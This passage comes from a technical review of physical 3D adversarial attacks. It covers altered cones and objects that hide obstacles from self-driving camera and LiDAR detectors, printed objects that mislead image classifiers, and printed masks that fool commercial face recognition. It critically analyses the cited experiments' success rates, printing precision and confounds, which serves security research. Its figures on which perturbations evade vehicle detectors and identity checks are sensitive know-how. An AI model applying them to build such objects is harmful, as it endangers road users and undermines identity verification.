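| Unoptimised, grey | 5.45% | 0.2625 |
| Shape only | 5.91% | 0.2519 |
| Colour only | 48.64% | 0.1357 |
| Shape and colour | 63.19% | 0.1298 |

For BEVDet, changing the shape alone produced only 8% of the drop that changing shape and colour together produced. This was a smaller effect than inserting a plain cylinder had. Once the attacker could change the colours, moving the vertices as well added almost nothing.

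This is the clearest result on shape and cameras in these experiments, because BEVDet uses only cameras. The attacker could also deform the mesh considerably, since it had 1,642 vertices and the deformation limit was five times MSF-ADV's.

Image resolution may be part of the explanation. BEVDet shrinks each image to 704 by 256 pixels. At that size, the cylinder's faces, about 5 centimetres high, would be little more than one pixel high from 20 metres away. Differences in shading between neighbouring faces would then blur together, while a broad patch of colour would remain visible. Shading also has a limited range on a grey object, because tilting its faces can't turn them red or blue.

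The starting shape had a larger effect. With optimised colours and vertices, a cube lowered BEVDet's score to 0.088 and a sphere lowered it to 0.153. Li and colleagues suggest this is because a cube is more like a vehicle. The cube was also somewhat bigger than the sphere, which again gave the attacker more surface to paint.

The full attack, which included colour, did not depend on an exact position. An object optimised half a metre from a vehicle still removed about 40% of detections when placed 3 metres away, compared with 44% at the original distance. The attack also worked on other detectors, though not equally well. An object made for BEVDet reduced BEVFormer's score from 0.340 to 0.283, while one made for BEVFormer reduced it to 0.165. Li and colleagues did not run these tests with shape alone, which had only a small effect even under the best conditions.

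### Why one shape succeeds and another fails

MSF-ADV's shapes succeeded in at least 91% of scenes, while shape had almost no effect on BEVDet or EPNet. The main reason is probably that the attacks had different goals. To go undetected, an object only needs to look less like a cone or a bench, and the attacker controls its entire surface. Hiding a car with a nearby object is harder because most of the car remains visible and still looks like a car.

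MSF-ADV also had the advantage of optimising for individual scenes at short range, while the other attacks had to work for thousands of cars at many distances. The altered cones in *AdvMTO* are an intermediate case, because they had to hide only themselves but one shape had to work in many scenes. They succeeded about 42% of the time against BEVFormer. No experiment using shape alone has varied the goal and the number of scenes separately, so it is unclear how much each affects the success rate.

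### What the inserted image leaves out

These tests insert a synthetic object into a real driving recording. Tu and colleagues leave out shadows, reflective materials and transparency because simulating them would take too much computation. MSF-ADV's cone casts no shadow on the road either. Abdelfattah and colleagues light their object with a sun fixed at 45 degrees, whatever the weather in the recording.

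Comparing the altered object with an unaltered one removes some of these errors, since both lack a shadow on the road. The comparison can't correct for shadows that the deformation itself would create. A dent may be darker in reality than when rendered because its rim blocks the light, and the attacker has optimised the shape for its rendered appearance.

A real camera also adds noise, blurs edges and adjusts its exposure, and a moving car adds motion blur. These effects are present in the recorded background but not in the rendered cone. At 35 metres, MSF-ADV's 2-centimetre displacements cover less than half a pixel, so a slightly soft lens could remove much of their effect. The 96% success rate at that distance is therefore less certain to hold with a real camera than the rate at 7 metres.

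A digital insertion also doesn't test whether anyone can make the object accurately. A commercial checking program accepted all of MSF-ADV's cones for 3D printing, although some of their faces still cut through each other. Simplifying the mesh reduced the share of such faces to 0.46%, which would make printing easier, but it also reduced the success rate from 100% to 92%. Li and colleagues avoided the problem in their physical test by keeping the cylinder's shape fixed and printing only its colours.

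## Tests with 3D-printed objects and real cameras

Neither of the groups that introduced these attacks in 2018 photographed a physical copy of an altered shape. Xiao and colleagues tested MeshAdv only on rendered images. They treated images from the renderer Mitsuba as a good estimate of what a real camera would capture, but their targeted attacks, which were created with a different renderer, rarely worked even in Mitsuba.

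To test a defence, Liu and colleagues took 500 photographs of ordinary oranges under patterns of light from a projector. Networks trained on a standard collection of small images recognised the oranges 4.6% of the time. Adding rendered images with random lighting to the training data raised this to 40.4%, and adding images with adversarial lighting raised it to 65.8%. The oranges kept their natural shape, so the experiment is evidence about lighting only.

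### A small cone on a paper road

The most direct evidence on shape alone comes from MSF-ADV, the attack on cameras and LiDAR in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. The researchers tested it on a miniature road in their laboratory because they had lost access to their test car and a traffic cone 1 metre high would have required an industrial 3D printer. They made the road from A4 sheets printed with a picture of a road, at a scale of 1:6.67, which made the cone 15 centimetres high. An iPhone 8 Plus took the images, and a real LiDAR recorded the points, which the researchers then scaled up to full size.

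They printed an unaltered cone as well as an altered one and placed both at the same 20 random positions. As in the digital tests, an attack succeeded only if the networks for both sensors missed the altered cone. In a transfer test, they replaced the LiDAR network with an older one that they hadn't used to make the shape:

| | Original LiDAR network | Older LiDAR network (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
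| Unaltered cone detected | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Attack succeeded | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Attack succeeded where the unaltered cone was detected | 18 of 19 | 14 of 16 |

The camera network therefore missed the altered cone at at least 18 of the 20 positions. This test went further than the digital ones because its images included the shadows, noise and blur that MSF-ADV's renderer had left out.

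The transfer test is less informative about cameras, because both columns use the same camera network.

### How often did the camera detect the unaltered cone?

The misses are evidence of an attack on the camera only if the camera network usually detected the unaltered cone. The paper gives a single detection rate for the two networks together and doesn't specify whether detection by one of them was enough. It probably was, because the altered cone had a detection rate of 10% and the attack had a success rate of 90%, where success meant that both networks missed the cone. The researchers had also counted detection by either network as enough in their defence tests.

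If that rule applied here, the LiDAR network may have made some of the 19 detections alone. It would also mean that neither the camera network nor the older LiDAR network found the unaltered cone at four positions. If both columns come from the same photographs, the camera network would then have missed the unaltered cone at four or more of the 20 positions, and possibly at many more. If a detection instead required both networks, the camera network must have found the unaltered cone at 19 or more positions, and there would be little doubt about the attack's effect on that network. Separate results for the camera network would settle the question.

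As the bottom row of the table shows, three of the 17 successes in the transfer test came at positions where the networks had already missed the unaltered cone, so 14 out of 16 is the fairer figure. In the main test, both networks missed the unaltered cone at only one position, and at least one of them detected the altered cone there.

With only 20 positions, 18 successes give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 97%. Even this interval treats the positions as independent, although they all involve the same cone in the same room, within an area of 6 by 6 centimetres. Seen from about 45 centimetres away, the cone's direction changes by less than 8 degrees from one side of that area to the other. The researchers chose the area because it gave the highest detection rate for the unaltered cone, which makes the baseline better but leaves the rest of the road untested.

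At full scale, the cone would have been 3 to 3.5 metres from the car. The researchers give a braking distance of 7 metres at 25 miles per hour, so a car that first detected the cone at 3 metres would already be too late to stop. The attack has to work from farther away, where the same dents cover fewer pixels.

The attacker also knew the scene, because the researchers optimised the shape against an image and a point cloud recorded in the same miniature set-up. A real attacker could photograph a road in advance, as the researchers assume, but the light might change before the car arrived.

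### A full-size cube in front of a LiDAR

The researchers tested one full-size object, a 75-centimetre cube that stood in for a rock, by driving around it on a quiet road in a car fitted with a LiDAR. Apollo's LiDAR network detected an unaltered box of the same size in 84 of 99 frames and the altered cube in 1 of 108.

The difference is large, but the researchers report no camera results for the cube, and a dent affects LiDAR data much more directly than an image. The two objects may also have been made of different materials, since the researchers mention 3D printing only for the altered cube. The strength of a laser reflection depends on the material, and Apollo's network uses that strength as an input.

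### What a printer can reproduce

An altered shape can work in front of a camera only if the printer reproduces the changes. A rough calculation suggests that this was realistic for MSF-ADV's cone but would be difficult for the finer deformations from 2018.

At a scale of 1:6.67, MSF-ADV's displacement bound of 2 centimetres becomes 3 millimetres, about eight times the printer's precision of 0.38 millimetres. The tightest bound in the digital tests, half a centimetre, would allow at most 0.75 millimetres on the small cone, only twice the precision. Shapes with that bound still worked in most digital scenes, but the researchers don't report printing one.

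Liu and colleagues compared their shapes with random ones under a bound of 0.002 units per axis. If a model 2 units wide is printed 20 centimetres wide, the bound becomes 0.2 millimetres, about half the precision of MSF-ADV's printer, so printing would lose much of the relief. The object would have to be 38 centimetres wide for the bound to equal the printer's precision, and about 3 metres wide to have the same margin over that precision as the cone.

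Controlling shading requires even more accurate printing. A triangle 0.03 units high, like the small one in the earlier example, would be 3 millimetres high in the 20-centimetre print. The attacker tilts it by 3.8 degrees, but a printing error of 0.38 millimetres at one corner would tilt it by 7.2 degrees, in a direction that may not help the attack.

MeshAdv's deformations were probably finer still. The earlier estimate from its reported loss gave a typical tilt of 0.2 degrees, which moves a vertex by 0.01 millimetres on a triangle 3 millimetres high. A broad bulge would be easier to print, since the same tilt over 5 centimetres adds up to 0.17 millimetres. An attacker could also use a better printer, make the object larger or allow a coarser deformation, which people would notice more easily.

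MSF-ADV's own printability tests mostly check whether a printer can accept the file at all. Every altered cone passed the commercial checking program and was watertight, meaning its surface had no gaps. Neither result is very informative. The cones made without a smoothness penalty passed too, although most of their faces cut through other faces. Moving vertices doesn't change which of them are joined, so a closed surface stays closed however the attacker moves them.

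The researchers therefore also measured self-intersection and curvature, which indicate how precise the printer has to be. The smoothness penalty greatly reduced both. Merging vertices to simplify the mesh was a poor substitute. Without the penalty, merging left 39% of the faces intersecting and lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 90%.

All of these measures describe the digital file. A more direct check would be to scan the finished cone, render the scan, and compare the networks' outputs on it with their outputs on the original mesh. This would separate the effects of printing errors from those of a real camera and real light.

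### Coloured objects filmed from all sides

Huang and colleagues covered a much wider range of views with TT3D, which changes colours as well as shape. They printed 20 objects in colour, ten made with ResNet-101 as the surrogate network and ten with DenseNet-121. They filmed each object against three backgrounds, slowly moving a smartphone around it in a full circle, which gave 200 frames per video. The surrogate network output the attacker's chosen label in 76.45% to 91.55% of frames, depending on the network and background.

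That is a high rate for a targeted attack tested from so many directions. The optimisation had used only a plain white background, so the real backgrounds were new. Huang and colleagues had prepared for other changes by averaging the loss over random poses, distances and viewpoints, and by varying the contrast and blur of the rendered images.

The prints also fooled other networks, with success rates from 21% to 90%. Averaged over ten networks and the three backgrounds, the rate was 52% for objects made with ResNet-101 and 38% for those made with DenseNet-121. Both averages are about 13 percentage points below those for rendered objects, but the comparison is approximate because the rendered tests used 100 objects and the physical ones 20. There were only ten prints per surrogate, so one object that fails from every side lowers the rate by ten percentage points. The differences between backgrounds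 could therefore be due to one or two objects.

This success can't be credited to shape, because every print also had altered colours. In the rendered tests, changing only the colours had fooled the surrogate networks about as often as changing both. The moved vertices may have helped the prints fool the networks, or the printer may have failed to reproduce them without affecting the result. Finding out would require printing each object in four versions: unaltered, with only the shape changed, with only the colours changed, and with both changed. Huang and colleagues report results only for the last version. The lack of unaltered prints matters less here than in the cone test, because a network would rarely output a randomly chosen target label by accident.

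### Printed masks and face recognition

*Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes AT3D, a printed mask that covers part of the wearer's face and causes a face recognition network to misidentify the wearer as someone else. The network converts each face image into a list of numbers and accepts two images as the same person if their lists are similar enough. AT3D is a useful comparison because its designers tried giving up control over individual vertices.

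One version of the attack changes vertex positions and colours directly, following MeshAdv. The other uses a morphable model, a statistical model of human faces in which a small set of coefficients determines the whole mesh:

$$S = \bar{S} + B_{\text{id}}\,\alpha + B_{\text{exp}}\,\beta, \qquad T = \bar{T} + B_{\text{tex}}\,\tau$$

$\bar{S}$ and $\bar{T}$ are the shape and colours of an average face, and the matrices $B$ contain typical ways faces differ. The attacker adjusts 80 coefficients $\alpha$ for the person's face shape, 64 coefficients $\beta$ for the expression and 80 coefficients $\tau$ for the colours. These 224 numbers control a mesh with 35,709 vertices. As with the smooth waves of Mariani and colleagues, the attacker can't move one vertex without moving its neighbours.

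Yang and colleagues compared the two versions digitally on 400 pairs of people. These are the success rates with the network ArcFace as the surrogate, and the rates at which the same masks fooled a commercial face recognition service:

| Area covered | ArcFace: vertices | ArcFace: coefficients | Service: vertices | Service: coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 63.25% | 96.50% | 28.00% | 53.75% |
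| Eyes and nose | 96.75% | 100.0% | 75.00% | 87.00% |
| Lower face | 59.00% | 91.00% | 32.00% | 50.25% |

The coefficient version did better in every row, although it sometimes did worse against another network, CosFace. Its surfaces stayed about as smooth as real faces, while the vertex version's became rougher as the allowed changes grew. Adding Chamfer, Laplacian and edge-length penalties to the vertex version hardly affected its success rate and made the surface only slightly smoother. Yang and colleagues suggest that the mesh has too many vertices for these penalties to keep it natural.

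But the coefficients may not explain all of the advantage. The coefficient version starts from the victim's face, which the network already matches to the victim. In a test on a second set of photographs, with masks over the eyes and nose and ResNet50 as the surrogate, it fooled the service 84.75% of the time. When Yang and colleagues started from the attacker's face instead, the rate fell to 41.50%, below the vertex version's 62.75%. They don't specify where the vertex version started. If it also started from the attacker's face, the advantage came from the starting point, not the coefficients.

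With masks over the eyes and nose and ArcFace as the surrogate, optimising only the shape coefficients fooled the service 84.25% of the time, compared with 77.50% for colour alone and 87.00% for both. The shape-only result may not be due to shape alone, because if this test used the usual starting point, those masks already had the victim's colours. Yang and colleagues report no result for a mask that copies the victim without further optimisation, so the contribution of the altered shape is unknown.

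The physical tests used printed masks for 50 pairs of attacker and victim. Three commercial services rated the attackers' bare faces as 9% to 24% similar to the victims' faces on average, and their masked faces as 75% to 84% similar. The masks also fooled complete systems that check for fake faces, though less reliably. One device matched 33 of the 50 wearers to their victims, and 23 of those 33 also passed its fake-face check. On three other devices, each tested with ten pairs, the masks succeeded six, seven and three times.

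These results are good evidence that printed masks can mislead real face recognition systems. They don't show whether coefficients work better than vertices after printing, because Yang and colleagues report no printed masks from the vertex version. The masks also had optimised colours and were compared with a bare face. A printed copy of the victim's eyes and nose might have raised the similarity scores considerably by itself.

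### Physical tests in 2025 and 2026

A search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no camera test of a printed object altered only in shape. Reviews of earlier work in two 2026 papers are consistent with this. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* mentions printed, optimised shapes only for LiDAR. For ordinary cameras, it lists the turtle that Athalye and colleagues printed, along with stickers and camouflage. According to *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, research on 3D physical attacks has moved towards surface texture, for example on vehicles.

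*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) points out that attacks on LiDAR data typically need complex equipment such as industrial-grade 3D printers, while an attacker who only has to fool a camera can use a cheaper patch. A printed shape is therefore likely to be most attractive when the target includes a LiDAR, because colour barely affects LiDAR.

In recent physical experiments, *Tex3D* tests only altered textures, while *OBJVanish* (2025) generates new 3D objects but uses them to evade LiDAR detectors. Varying the attributes of a single object didn't produce an attack that worked across LiDAR detectors, but combinations of several objects worked against most of them.

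*Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025) tests shape without texture by hiding people from the image detector YOLOv3 with solid white patches whose outlines are optimised. The paper argues that such attacks should survive real conditions better than coloured patterns, because lighting and camera sensors distort colours more than geometry. This is plausible for a flat patch, whose outline stays the same when the light changes. The shading of a deformed mesh does change with the light, so the argument applies to attacks like MeshAdv only where they work through the object's outline. The experiment drew the patches into existing images, so it doesn't test the argument under real light.
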